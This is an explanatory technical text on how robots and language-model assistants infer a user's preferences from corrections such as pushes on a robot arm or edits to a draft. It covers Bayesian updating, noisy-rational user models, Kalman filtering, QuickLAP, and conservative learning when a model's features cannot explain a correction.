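# Learning a user's preferences from a few corrections

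## What a correction tells a system, and what it leaves open

Learning preferences from corrections means working out what a person wants in general from how they change one thing a machine did. A correction can be anything a user does or says to change the result, such as pushing a robot arm, editing a draft, or typing a complaint into a chat window. Corrections are easy for researchers to collect because people make them anyway while getting a job done. But people usually fix the case at hand without explaining why.

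Much of the theory comes from robotics. Standard controllers treat a human push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its planned path once the person lets go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) argues that people often push a robot because it is doing the task wrongly, so a push carries information about the goal the robot should have had. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar view of writing assistants built on large language models (LLMs). Its system reads the user's edits and writes a short description of what the user seems to like.

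### Two corrections

A robot arm is carrying a cup across a kitchen, and the person beside it pushes the arm down because they think it is too high above the table. An assistant drafts a 240-word email to a client, and the user deletes half of it and sends the rest without comment.

Both corrections look easy to read, and both fit several preferences that would lead to quite different behaviour the next day.

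| Correction | A preference that fits | What the user would then want elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Push on the arm | Carry things low over this table | Plates low here too; no change over the counter |
| | Carry breakable things low, in case they slip | Glasses low everywhere; a sponge at any height |
| | Keep the arm away from my body | More distance from people, at whatever height |
| Halved email | Write short emails | Shorter drafts to everyone |
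| | Be brief with clients | Colleagues still get the full version |
| | Leave out the pricing details | Emails of any length, without prices |
| | Nothing lasting: the client had already phoned about half of it | No change at all |

The robot cannot tell from a correction what was wrong, because pushing an arm with seven joints changes many things at once. Losey and colleagues describe a person who means to bring a cup closer to the table and accidentally tilts it. The robot also learns little from what the person leaves uncorrected, such as a tilt, because the person may not have noticed it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) point out in *Asking Smarter Questions* that people have limited attention. Someone teaching a robot to carry a knife through a cluttered kitchen may steer it carefully around the stove but be much less consistent about keeping it away from people.

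A system also cannot tell from a correction alone why the user made it. The best evidence comes from medicine, where software listens to a consultation and drafts a clinical note, which a clinician then revises. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 such encounters and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that nothing in the model's input supported. The clinician may have examined the patient, or spoken to a colleague off the recording. A model that treated such an edit as a correction of its writing would infer a preference from a fact it never had. The last row of the table shows the same situation in an office. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, assumed that a hidden preference drives every edit in a given context, and they tested their method on a user simulated by GPT-4, which had no outside information of this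 kind to add.

A correction also leaves open where else it applies. Gao and colleagues give the example of a person who writes informally to family and formally to colleagues; the same edit would be right in one setting and wrong in the other. Jeong and colleagues distinguish edits that reflect clinicians' general needs from "personal" edits, such as those reflecting a liking for bullet points, which should not change anyone else's notes. For coding assistants, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *TellOnce* that some corrections express a general expectation while others belong to a single project.

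Users differ in how much information their corrections provide. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) sorts replies to a faulty answer into three levels, depending on whether the user supplies the fix, names the problem without fixing it, or only writes something like "Wrong." The halved email belongs to the first level because it contains the whole fix, but it doesn't explain why the user made the change or how widely it should apply.

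### What the system believes

A preference here means what the user wants across situations, which the system can only infer. Robotics papers usually describe preferences in terms of features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour such as the height of a cup above the table, its angle, or the length of an email. A preference is then a set of weights on these features, and a user who cares a lot about height has a large weight on it.

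The hypothesis space is the set of preferences the system can consider. If designers give a robot three features, say speed, height above the table and distance from a laptop, the space contains every way of trading those three off against each other. It doesn't include a preference for keeping away from the user, so the robot can't learn that preference however many times the user pushes it away.

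The likelihood is how probable the correction would be if a given preference were the true one, for example, how probable this push would be if the person wanted cups carried low. The posterior is the set of probabilities the system assigns to all the possible preferences after the push. It depends on the likelihoods and on the probabilities the system assigned beforehand.

The scope of a correction is the set of situations in which the user wants it to apply. Spillover is a change in behaviour on tasks outside that scope. For example, a user who wanted one short email might start getting overly short summaries of legal contracts. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that keep a memory of their users, tests for a related fault called over-personalization.

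To estimate how probable a push is, the system needs a model of the person pushing. Researchers assume the user is noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they usually pick the better action and make large mistakes less often than small ones. If the system instead assumed that the user always chose the best available correction, a single clumsy shove would make it rule out the user's true preference. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the noisy model to nearly every kind of feedback by treating it as a choice among things the person could have done. The person at the table, for example, could have pushed sideways or pushed harder. If they wanted the cup lower, pushing straight down takes little effort, so that preference makes the push likely. A mostly sideways shove that happened to lower the cup a little would be much less likely under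 the same preference.

The model is still the standard one for training language models on human choices, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). Its parameter β represents how consistently the user picks the better option, and most methods fix it in advance. Setting β too high is especially harmful. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that a system that overestimates its users' consistency gets their preferences badly wrong because it treats their mistakes as intentional.

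### Not understood, or understood in too many ways

There are two quite different reasons why a system might be unsure after a correction, and they are easy to confuse.

A correction is poorly understood when no preference in the hypothesis space makes it likely. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot to keep it away from her body. The robot has a feature for distance from the table but none for distance from people. The push also happens to move the arm nearer the table, so an ordinary learner infers that she wants it there. Tracking uncertainty carefully does not prevent this mistake, because the robot estimates only which of its hypotheses is right, not whether any of them is. The follow-up, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*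 (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), therefore re-estimates β from what the person does. It calls the result situational confidence, and a low value means that none of the robot's hypotheses explains the input well.

The halved email is a clear example of a correction without a reason. The table lists four explanations, and each makes the edit quite likely. Situational confidence would be high because some preference explains the edit very well, but the assistant still would not know which preference led the user to make it.

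A robot may be unable to use a correction that comes with a reason, and it may be able to use one that doesn't. If someone says "stay away from me", a robot with no feature for distance from a person cannot use that reason. But when someone silently pushes a cup straight down, a robot that only has a feature for height above the table can interpret the push well enough, though only in terms of height.

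The two cases call for different remedies. When none of the preferences a system can represent explains a correction, the system should change its estimates less, and someone eventually has to add the missing feature. Asking the user to choose among those preferences does not help, because the true one is not among them. With the silent email edit, the system can usefully ask the user to choose ("shorter for clients, or shorter always?") or wait for a second edit in a different setting to separate the candidates. Ignoring the edit would waste sound evidence that the user wanted this email shorter. The system that Zhou and colleagues built for coding agents is cautious and does not make a correction an active rule if its meaning or scope stays unclear.

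Telling the two apart is hard. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm through a whole movement while keeping the cup away from their bodies, a goal the robot had no feature for. Some of the paths also kept well clear of a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for. From one of those paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. Bobu and colleagues warn that a richer hypothesis space makes this problem worse, because it more often contains something that fits. A language model can put almost any preference into words, so it would probably find a plausible reading of nearly every edit and rarely detect that the right one was missing.

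### Learning too much and learning too little

If a system learns too little from a correction, the user has to make it again. Losey and colleagues had ten people correct a robot arm carrying a cup. In one condition, the robot yielded to each push and then returned to its original plan; in the other, it updated its goal. Participants used less force and spent less time correcting the robot that learned. They also rated whether each robot had understood what they wanted on a seven-point scale, and the robot that learned averaged 5.10, compared with 1.70 for the other. The sample was small and technically trained, and the researchers had told everyone what to correct, but the gap is very large.

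A system can store a correction and still fail to follow it. Zhou and colleagues built 19 coding tasks from real cases in which an agent had gone against a user's correction. With no record of past corrections, agents running on six models met 31.6% of the applicable preferences. With Mem0, a commercial-style memory system, they met 42.5%. The tasks come from known conflicts, so these results probably overstate how often agents fail in ordinary use.

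Learning too much from a correction also makes more work for the user, because the system starts getting wrong something it used to do right. Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted the cup nearer the table but tended to pull it towards their own body too. A robot that learned from every aspect of the correction picked up both changes, and the person then had to undo the unintended one. The person made corrections in 5.24 time steps on average with this robot, compared with 3.56 with a robot that updated only one feature per correction.

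For language assistants, the best evidence comes from people judging answers to their own questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of answers from the same model, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. When the model was instructed to use memories wherever it could, participants preferred the answer without them 49.3% of the time and the personalized one 34.6%. When it was instructed to use them only where they would clearly help, participants preferred the personalized answer slightly more often, 43.3% to 40.6%. These figures don't measure the effect of corrections alone, because the study selected pairs where memory made a large difference, and the memories included biography and recent events as well as stated preferences. But in the paper's own example, which is close to the email case, a user who once asked for explanations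 tailored to their profession later asks for a general overview of a topic and gets a narrow answer.

Guarding against one error tends to increase the risk of the other. When Losey and colleagues tested the one-feature rule with twelve people, in a task where only the cup's height was wrong, the rule prevented accidental changes to the cup's angle but gave the robot a worse estimate of the height, the one thing people were trying to teach. One error is also likely to be easier to notice than the other. Users know at once that the robot has not learned when they have to push its arm down again. But if a contract summary omits a clause because of an email the user shortened last month, the user may not notice the omission, or may never connect it to the email.

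### From one correction to a tested change

Between the push or the edit and any lasting change in behaviour, a careful system has six things to do.

1. Update its belief about what the user wants, given the correction.
2. Judge whether any preference it can consider explains the correction. Bobu and colleagues' real-time method makes this judgement first, because it determines how large the update should be.
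3. Set the scope: this cup or all cups, this client or all email.
4. Ask the user, or act on its best guess.
5. Store the lesson, either as a note the system reads later or through further training of the model itself.
6. Test what changed, on the task the user corrected and on tasks the user never mentioned.

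## Updating a belief about preferences from one correction

The standard way to learn from a correction is Bayesian updating, in which the system shifts probability towards the preferences that would make the correction likely. This assumes that the person's true preference is among the hypotheses the system considers.

### How likely was this push?

The robot needs a way to score the paths it could take. The usual choice is a cost that adds up the features of a path, each multiplied by a weight:

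cost(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

Here ξ is a path, Φ(ξ) is the list of its feature values summed along the way, and θ is the list of weights. A large weight on height penalizes high paths. A robot that knew θ would take the path that minimizes the weighted sum of features. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017), whose method most later work extends, uses a reward to maximize instead, which changes only the signs.

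The formula scores whole paths, but a push is a force at one moment. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore bend the robot's planned path in the direction of the force, spreading the bend smoothly along the path, and treat the result as the path the person would have liked. The robot can then compare the features of the two paths. In the kitchen example, the bent path's height feature might be 2 units lower than the planned path's.

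The noisily rational model of the user now gives a probability for the push. Bobu and colleagues write it as

P(push | θ) ∝ exp(−β (θ · Φ(ξ_H) + λ‖u‖²))

where ξ_H is the bent path, u is the force the person applied, and λ sets how much people dislike effort. A push is more likely if it leads to a cheap path under θ and takes little force. The parameter β controls how sharply probability falls as cost rises. At β = 0 every push is equally likely whatever the person wants, so the robot can learn nothing from it. The calculations here fix β in advance instead of estimating it from the push.

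Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with what the robot believed before:

P(θ | push) = P(push | θ) P(θ) / P(push)

The hard part hides in the "∝" sign of the likelihood. To get a real probability, the robot must divide by a total over every push the person could have made, and it must do so separately for each θ. An arm with seven joints cannot do that while someone is leaning on it. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore use Laplace's method, which approximates the whole total from its behaviour around a single path, and the path they pick is the one the robot was already following. Almost everything cancels:

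P(push | θ) ≈ exp(−β θ · ΔΦ), with ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)

ξ_R is the robot's planned path. The effort term is the same for every θ, so it makes no difference to the comparison and drops out. All the robot needs from the push is the change in features.

### The cup, worked through

Suppose the robot considers three weights on height, 0, 0.5 and 1, and starts by giving each the same probability. The push changes the height feature by −2, and β is 1, so the likelihood of the push under each weight is exp(2 × weight).

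| Weight on height | Before | Likelihood | After one push | After a second identical push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (height doesn't matter) | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 1 (height matters a lot) | 0.33 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The three likelihoods add up to 11.11, and 7.39 divided by 11.11 is 0.67. The likelihoods can exceed 1 because of the approximation, but only their ratios matter. For the second push, the robot multiplies its updated probabilities by the same likelihoods and rescales the results to add up to 1.

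The result depends heavily on β. One push would raise the probability of the largest weight from 0.33 to 0.37 if β were 0.1, and to 0.95 if β were 3.

The result also depends on the approximation. If the person could only push the arm down by 2, push it up by 2, or leave it alone, the robot could compute the total exactly, and with β at 1 the largest weight would end up with a probability of 0.46 instead of 0.67. The approximation overstates this probability because it treats the robot's current path as close to the best one, when the person has just pushed the arm away from it. It also makes any downward push, however gentle, favour the largest weight available, even though a light push from someone who could easily have pushed harder should suggest a mild preference.

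The last column of the table also assumes that the pushes are independent given the person's preference, since only then is it correct to multiply their likelihoods. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where they clearly aren't. Two robot arms are carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet patch on a table, and the person can only push one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm away from the wet patch also moves it towards the other arm and squeezes the bag, so the person has to correct the second arm too. A robot that interprets the first push on its own concludes that the person wants the bag squeezed. Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of pushes by how good the paths were along the way and how much effort the pushes took, then compare that score with the score of the best sequence the person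 could have given under each θ. In their user studies, people conveyed what they wanted better to this robot than to one that treated each push separately.

The table would be the same if the person had only meant to push the arm away from her body, because the probabilities must add up to 1 across the possible weights on height.

### One running estimate

Three candidate weights are easy to track. In practice, there are several weights and each can take any value, so Bajcsy and colleagues keep and update only the most probable set of weights.

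Their rule follows from the formulas above in a few lines. Take a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior centred on the current estimate θ̂, with variance α. Multiply it by the approximate likelihood with β = 1, and take the logarithm. Leaving out constants, this gives

−θ · ΔΦ − (θ − θ̂)² / 2α

After a downward push ΔΦ is negative, so the first term keeps growing as the weight on height rises. The second term pulls the weight back towards the old estimate. The peak lies where the slope is zero:

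−ΔΦ − (θ − θ̂)/α = 0

Rearranging gives the online rule:

new weight = old weight − α × change in feature

With α = 0.2 and a change of −2, the weight on height goes up by 0.4. The robot then replans the rest of its path with the new weight while the person is still there. If there are several features, the same rule applies to each. The rule is nearly identical to an older one, the Preference Perceptron, which other researchers derived without this model of the person. This is some evidence that the rule does not depend on the details of the approximation.

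Losey and colleagues compared the rule with simply keeping the bent path. In a simulation where the user wanted coffee kept away from a laptop, each bend fixed the path only locally, so the changes had to accumulate. The learning robot replanned the whole route, and after four corrections it avoided the laptop without help. Learning a weight also lets the robot apply a correction elsewhere in the task. If someone corrects it to move lower over one table, it should also move lower over a second.

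In the ten-person cup study, which Bajcsy and colleagues first published, participants did not find the learning robot's responses easier to anticipate than the ordinary robot's, rating them 4.70 and 4.90 on average on a seven-point scale. One participant said a hard enough push seemed to make the robot "fall into another mode". The researchers had also given the robot the only two features that mattered in each task, which made the problem much easier than it would be in a real kitchen.

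### What a single estimate throws away

A robot that stores only a weight of 0.4 has no record of the corrections that produced it. The weight could come from one push, or from fifty pushes in both directions that happened to leave it at 0.4. The next push will change the weight by the same amount in both cases, though the robot has far more reason to keep its estimate after fifty pushes.

Storing the spread of the belief as well would not fix this by itself. In the approximate model, the logarithm of the likelihood is a straight line in θ. Multiplying a bell curve by such a likelihood slides it along without making it any narrower, so a robot with this model would be exactly as unsure after fifty pushes as before the first. (In the table above, the belief does narrow, but only because the list of weights stops at 1 and probability piles up there.)

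Losey and colleagues compared the online rule, which keeps a single estimate, with a fuller method that keeps a probability for each possible weight. They measured regret, which is how much worse the robot does than if it had known the preference from the start. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, normalized regret was 0.55 for the fuller method and 0.62 for the online rule. They call the difference negligible compared with not learning at all. But to make the fuller method run, they had to reduce the task to one unknown weight with two possible values. Tracking uncertainty should help most when the robot could confuse one feature with another, which can't happen in a task with only one unknown weight.

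*Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) describes a person pushing a coffee-carrying robot away from a laptop, with a table nearby. The online rule raises the penalty for both objects, so the robot then avoids the table as strongly as the laptop, even though the person may not mind it crossing the table.

### Tracking uncertainty with a Kalman filter

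Losey and O'Malley replace the fixed step size α with a Kalman filter, a standard tool for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, such as an aircraft's position from radar readings. In their method, the hidden quantity is the set of weights, and the measurement is the set of feature values on the path the person corrected.

The filter needs a guess at what a correction should look like. Losey and O'Malley assume that the person is aiming for the best path under their true weights and misses it by some random error. This brings in a quantity the online rule doesn't have, the sensitivity H, which is how much the features of the best path would change if a weight changed slightly. For a single weight, the filter does the following after each correction:

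gain K = P × H / (H² × P + N)

new weight = old weight + K × change in feature

new P = (1 − K × H) × P

P is the variance of the robot's estimate, so a large P means the robot is unsure. N is the variance of the person's error. With several features, P and N become matrices. The full version also adds a little to P before each correction, because people's preferences can drift.

Suppose that raising the weight on the cup's height by 1 would lower the best path by 2 units, so that H = −2, and let P start at 1 and N be 4. The person pushes the path down by 2 units, then does the same to the replanned path twice more. The three pushes move the weight by 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, and the variance falls from 1 to 0.5, then 0.33, then 0.25. Under the online rule with α = 0.2, each push would instead move the weight by 0.4.

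The sensitivity also determines which preferences the robot remains uncertain about. If the laptop is so far from the robot's path that no plausible correction would change the distance between them much, H is close to zero for that feature. The gain is then also close to zero, and the variance barely changes.

Losey and O'Malley use the variance in two ways. First, while the robot is still learning, it can choose the situations that will reduce its uncertainty most. The new P does not depend on what the person does, so the robot can compute in advance how much uncertainty each set-up would remove. In their simulations, a robot that was equally unsure about the laptop and the table chose to start between them, where a correction would be informative about both. When it was less sure about the table, it started nearer the table.

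Once the corrections have stopped, the robot can plan cautiously instead. It starts with its best estimate of the weights and adds variants one standard deviation away in each direction. It finds the best path under each variant, picks the variant whose best path scores worst, and plans as though that variant were true. If the robot has little uncertainty about the laptop but a lot about the table, it will avoid both. This is a sensible default when a mistake would be serious, but the robot will take a detour every time even if the user wanted it to cross the table.

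The filter was tested in simulation, without human participants, on 48 arrangements of laptop, table and starting point. The simulated user was designed to break the filter's assumptions. It moved only the worst point on the robot's path, and only part of the way towards where it should have been, whereas the filter assumes a user who aims for the best path with random error. The filter still learned faster than the Preference Perceptron, and actively choosing the arrangements helped most when the robot already had a good estimate of one weight but not the other.

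The new variance does not depend on what the person did, which makes planning ahead possible. The drawback is that a confusing push raises the robot's confidence as much as a clear one does.

### Separating features that change together

A robot may represent its uncertainty about whether a push was about the laptop or the table, but it needs different evidence to resolve that uncertainty. More pushes of the same kind won't help if the two always change together.

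In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) have the person correct the robot by moving objects instead of the robot's arm. The robot replays the same motion while the person rearranges a virtual scene until that motion becomes acceptable. If the person moves a laptop out of the way, the robot's path stays the same, so the laptop must have been the problem. In one test, a cup stood next to the laptop and only the laptop needed avoiding. When the corrections were movements of the robot arm, all four models marked the area around both objects. When the corrections were edits that moved the laptop, one model learned roughly the right area, two marked too wide an area, and the fourth failed. The researchers made these corrections themselves, so the test does not show whether ordinary users would think of moving the laptop.

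*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) studied what a system can learn from the wording of a request, using flight booking as the task. Suppose a user looks at three flights and says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and that flight is also the most expensive. A system that looked only at which flight the user chose might conclude that they like expensive flights. But the user called it "the JetBlue flight", not "the expensive flight", which suggests that the airline mattered and leaves open whether price did.

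Their model assumes that every utterance both picks out an option now and describes what the user wants in general, and that speakers give these two aims equal weight. It then applies Bayes' rule as before, with the utterance in place of the push. To test the model, the researchers paired up online workers to play 813 booking games, in which one player had hidden preferences over eight flight features. The games produced 2,568 utterances. The researchers measured how often the inferred preferences picked the right flight from three new ones, where guessing would be right 33% of the time.

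| What the model used | Correct choices on new flights |
|---|---|
| Only which flight the user meant | 52.8% |
| Only the description in the words | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

For comparison, a system that knew three of the eight weights perfectly and nothing about the rest would score 60.2%. The words helped most when the model had received only a few utterances, because people tend to mention the features they care about most. Choices became more useful as they accumulated, since each one provides a little evidence about every feature, including those the user never mentions. The early benefit of words is a good reason to use them in a system that has to learn from a handful of corrections. But "i like the cheap jetblue flight" could mean that the user likes JetBlue, or just that naming the airline was the quickest way to identify a cheap flight.

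### QuickLAP: a push and a sentence together

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines words with a physical correction in a single update. In its main example, a self-driving car is approaching a construction zone when the driver nudges the steering wheel and says "Stay away from the cones!" The nudge alone might mean that the driver wants to avoid cones, change lanes, or drive closer to the puddle on the other side.

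The system makes two calls to a language model. Both include the driver's words, how the nudge changed the features, the current weights, and a description of the scene. The first call returns a yes or no for whether the words are about each feature. The second returns a proposed change in each weight and a confidence between 0 and 1.

The yes-or-no answers go into the prior. A feature the driver was talking about gets an ordinary variance, so its weight can move freely, while any other feature gets a tiny variance that holds its weight almost still. The system then treats the proposed change as a noisy measurement of how far the weight ought to move, with less noise when the language model is more confident. Abi Nader and colleagues use rewards rather than costs, and for each feature their rule is

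change in weight = (σ² × ΔΦ + μ) / (Λ × σ² + 1)

where μ is the change proposed from the words, σ² is its noise, and Λ is 1 divided by the prior variance. It looks opaque, but it is a weighted average. The push on its own would move the weight by ΔΦ/Λ, which is the online rule again. The words on their own would move it by μ. Each counts in proportion to how precise it is.

In the cup example, suppose the person says "lower" while pushing. The push alone would move the weight by 0.4, with a prior variance of 0.2. If the language model proposes a change of 1, also with a variance of 0.2, the two count equally and the weight moves by their average, 0.7. If the push also tilted the cup by one unit, the online rule would have moved the weight on tilt by 0.2. Since "lower" doesn't refer to tilt, the system can cut that feature's variance a hundredfold, which limits the change in its weight to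 0.002.

In simulation, the words greatly reduced the error in the learned weights. On a driving task with a cone and a puddle, the error was 0.59 with pushes alone, 0.30 when the words were used only to select features, and 0.08 with QuickLAP. On a simulated robot arm, selecting features barely helped (0.100, against 0.102 for pushes alone), while QuickLAP reached 0.044. Most of the gain therefore came from the language model's proposed changes, and a variant that used those changes but left the push out of the formula did about as well as the full system.

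Real users gave a different picture. Fifteen people with no special expertise used a steering wheel and their voice to teach a simulated car.

| | Push only | Words only | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in what the car learned (lower is better) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| How understandable people found it | 2.03 | 3.40 | 3.83 |
| How collaborative people found it | 2.40 | 3.23 | 3.50 |

With real people, QuickLAP's error was significantly lower than that of both alternatives, but it improved on pushes alone by about a fifth, compared with more than 70% in simulation. The words-only variant lost almost all of its advantage. The simulated users had said things like "avoid the obstacle", which correspond directly to a feature, while real people said things like "move to the right lane", which don't. One participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, and the system's weighting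 limited the harm from the bad steering. People did not find QuickLAP significantly easier to use or more predictable than pushes alone.

The method also depends on the accuracy of the language model's confidence scores, and Abi Nader and colleagues did not test what happens when those scores are wrong. Even in the "words-only" variant, the language model was given the effect of the push when it proposed a change, so the full system may count some of the push twice, once in the formula and once in the proposal. The pipeline is also slow for a moving machine, because recording, transcription and the two calls take roughly three to six seconds in total.

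### When the person steps in

The methods described so far use what the person did but ignore when they did it. Someone who watches a robot for ten seconds before grabbing it has also shown that the first nine seconds were tolerable. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses this timing as evidence of what the person prefers. It draws on 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm picking up and placing objects.

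The system converts each correction into a set of comparisons. After the intervention, each point on the corrected path counts as better than the matching point on the path the robot had planned. Before the intervention, each moment counts as slightly better than the next, on the assumption that people step in once things have been getting worse for a while. A version that assumed the robot's behaviour first improves and then deteriorates did less well. The system uses the comparisons to learn a function that scores the robot's behaviour at any moment.

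Comparisons from after the intervention were more useful for inferring where the person wanted the object to go. Those from before it predicted more accurately how soon the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for those from after. A model that used both did well on both tasks but did not significantly beat the better single source on either. The results also held for people whose corrections the system had never seen.

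Wang and Fitzgerald also found that limiting the scoring function to a weighted sum of features, as the approach in this section does, made it much worse at inferring the person's goal. For the best set of comparisons, the mismatch between the inferred and true goals was 1.57 with a weighted sum and 0.07 with a small neural network. The gap may be smaller elsewhere, because their features describe things like progress and smoothness of motion, not height above a table. But the result suggests that a weighted sum can be a poor description of what people want even when the right features are available. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned scores to control a robot, so we don't yet know whether using timing would spare people a second push.

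## Learning less when no known preference explains the correction

A robot that keeps track of its uncertainty can still mistake a push away from someone's body for a correction of its height, because Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another. Suppose a robot starts out equally unsure about three preferences, which give a push probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After the push, it assigns the preferences those same probabilities. It would end up with the same beliefs if the probabilities of the push were 0.0005, 0.0003 and 0.0002, even though none of the preferences would then come close to explaining what the person did. Only P(push), the number that Bayes' rule divides by, would reflect this poor fit, and the division removes that information from the result.

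A robot can therefore be very confident in a completely wrong interpretation of a push. High uncertainty among the known preferences doesn't reveal the problem either, since it only means that several of them fit the push about equally well.

Bobu and colleagues (2018) use the effort of a push, which the ordinary online rule leaves out, to judge what a correction was for. If someone pushes hard sideways and the cup also comes down a little, she has worked much harder than lowering it required, so lowering it probably wasn't her goal. Their robot changes its weights less after such a push, which they call learning conservatively.

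### Estimating β along with the preference

Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β from the push instead of fixing it in advance. In the full version of the method, the robot keeps a joint belief, which is a probability for every combination of weights θ and confidence β, and updates it after each push:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(push | θ, β) × b(θ, β)

A small example shows why this makes the robot cautious. Suppose a person could push the arm in ten ways, and the robot considers three preferences, each with a different best push. Under each preference, the best push has a penalty of 0 and the other nine have a penalty of 2. β is either 3 or 0, and every combination of preference and β starts out equally likely. If β is 3, the best push under each preference has a probability of 0.98 and each of the others has a probability of 0.002. If β is 0, each push has a probability of 0.1 under every preference.

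| Belief after the push | The push is best under preference A | The push is best under none of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Preference A | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Preferences B and C | 0.08 each | 0.33 each |
| β is 0 | 0.23 | 0.98 |

In the right-hand column, nearly all the probability has moved to β = 0, where the three preferences predict the same thing, so the robot's beliefs about the preferences do not change. The robot needs no separate rule for ignoring the push.

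The absolute size of β means nothing in this model, because doubling every weight in θ and halving β gives the same probabilities. Bobu and colleagues (2020) therefore fix the magnitude of θ. A β is then low or high only compared with others that the robot computed in the same way.

The joint belief is practical when there is time to compute it. A robot can analyse whole demonstrations afterwards, and the computation for these used 19 sets of weights, nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, and 1,500 sample paths to represent everything the person could have done. During a correction, though, the robot has to replan while the person's hand is still on its arm. Each combination of θ and β needs its own total over all possible pushes, and the number of combinations grows quickly as designers add features, so even a coarse grid would usually be too slow.

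### How much of the push was wasted?

The real-time version estimates β without considering θ at all. It assumes that the person first decides what feature values she wants and then chooses a push that will produce them. The robot can see what change in features her push produced, so it looks for the gentlest push that would have produced the same change:

minimize ‖u‖² such that Φ(path bent by u) = Φ(path bent by the actual push)

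Call the answer u* and the actual push u_H. The difference between their squared efforts, ‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖², is the effort the person wasted if this change in features was all she wanted. After another Laplace approximation, the logarithm of the push's probability is, apart from a constant,

(k/2) log β − β × (wasted effort)

where k is the number of dimensions in a push, 7 for an arm with seven joints. The first term grows with β and the second shrinks. The total peaks where its slope is zero, which gives the estimate:

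β = k / (2(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The 2020 version also multiplies the wasted effort by λ, the constant for how much people dislike effort.

If a push has a squared effort of 4.2 where 4 would have been enough, β is 7 / 0.4 = 17.5. If it has a squared effort of 10 where 2 would have been enough, β is 7 / 16, or about 0.44. If the push is drawn as an arrow, and the cup's height changes in proportion to the arrow's downward part, then by Pythagoras the wasted effort is the squared length of the sideways part. The first push is about 13 degrees off vertical, and the second is about 63 degrees off.

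The estimate of β depends on the amount of wasted effort rather than its share of the total, so it falls when someone pushes harder in the same direction. If the push in the 13-degree example were hard enough to multiply both squared efforts by ten, β would be 1.75 instead of 17.5.

People often change a second feature by accident, so the robot computes β separately for each feature in its model. Bobu and colleagues do not discuss a drawback of this method. If someone deliberately lowers the cup and moves it away from the laptop in one diagonal push, about half the effort looks wasted for each feature, even though both features are in the model.

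### Turning β into a smaller update

The robot needs examples to judge whether 0.44 is low. Bobu and colleagues told people what to correct and recorded their pushes, so they knew whether each push was relevant, meaning that the robot had the feature being corrected. They computed β for each push, then fitted one curve to the values from relevant pushes and another to the values from irrelevant ones. When a new push arrives, the robot starts from even odds and compares the heights of the two curves at that push's β. If a β of 0.44 is nine times as common among irrelevant pushes as among relevant ones, the probability that this push is relevant is 0.1.

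The 2018 paper calls this yes-or-no variable r, for relevance. The 2020 paper calls it E, for explained, but it does the same job. The update becomes

new weight = old weight − α × w × change in feature

w = p L₁ / (p L₁ + (1 − p) L₀)

Here p is the probability that the push was relevant. L₁ is the likelihood of the change in features if the person was correcting something the robot has a feature for. L₀ is its likelihood if the change was a by-product, which the model treats as random scatter around the planned path. When p is 1, w is 1 and the robot follows the ordinary online rule. When p is 0, the feature weights don't change. If p is 0.1 and the two likelihoods are equal, w is 0.1, so a push that would have raised the weight on height by 0.4 raises it by 0.04.

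The likelihoods will often be unequal, and then the update can be much larger than p suggests. If L₀ is a tenth of L₁, w rises to 0.53 and the weight moves by 0.21, even though the robot started from a 90% chance that the push was irrelevant. L₀ falls quickly as the change in features gets bigger, so a large shove can cause a large update even if it was irrelevant. How quickly L₀ falls depends on ν, which sets how tightly the by-products should cluster around the planned path. Bobu and colleagues show that if ν is very small or very large, L₀ vanishes and the robot again learns fully from every push. They chose ν using the recorded pushes and had no automatic way to set it.

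### Tempered updating

Statisticians have a related remedy for models that are wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, studied linear regression with one false assumption: the model took the noise to be equally large everywhere, but in their data it varied. More data made things worse. As the sample grew, the posterior put its weight on ever more complicated models. They repaired it by raising the likelihood to a power η, which they call the learning rate:

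P(θ | data) ∝ P(data | θ)^η × P(θ)

Raising the likelihood to the power η gives ordinary Bayesian updating when η is 1, and the data have no effect when η is 0. Using a value in between is often called tempering. In the approximate model of a push, the likelihood is exp(−β θ · ΔΦ), so tempering is the same as multiplying β by η. Tempering with η = 0.1 would also shrink the change of 0.4 to 0.04.

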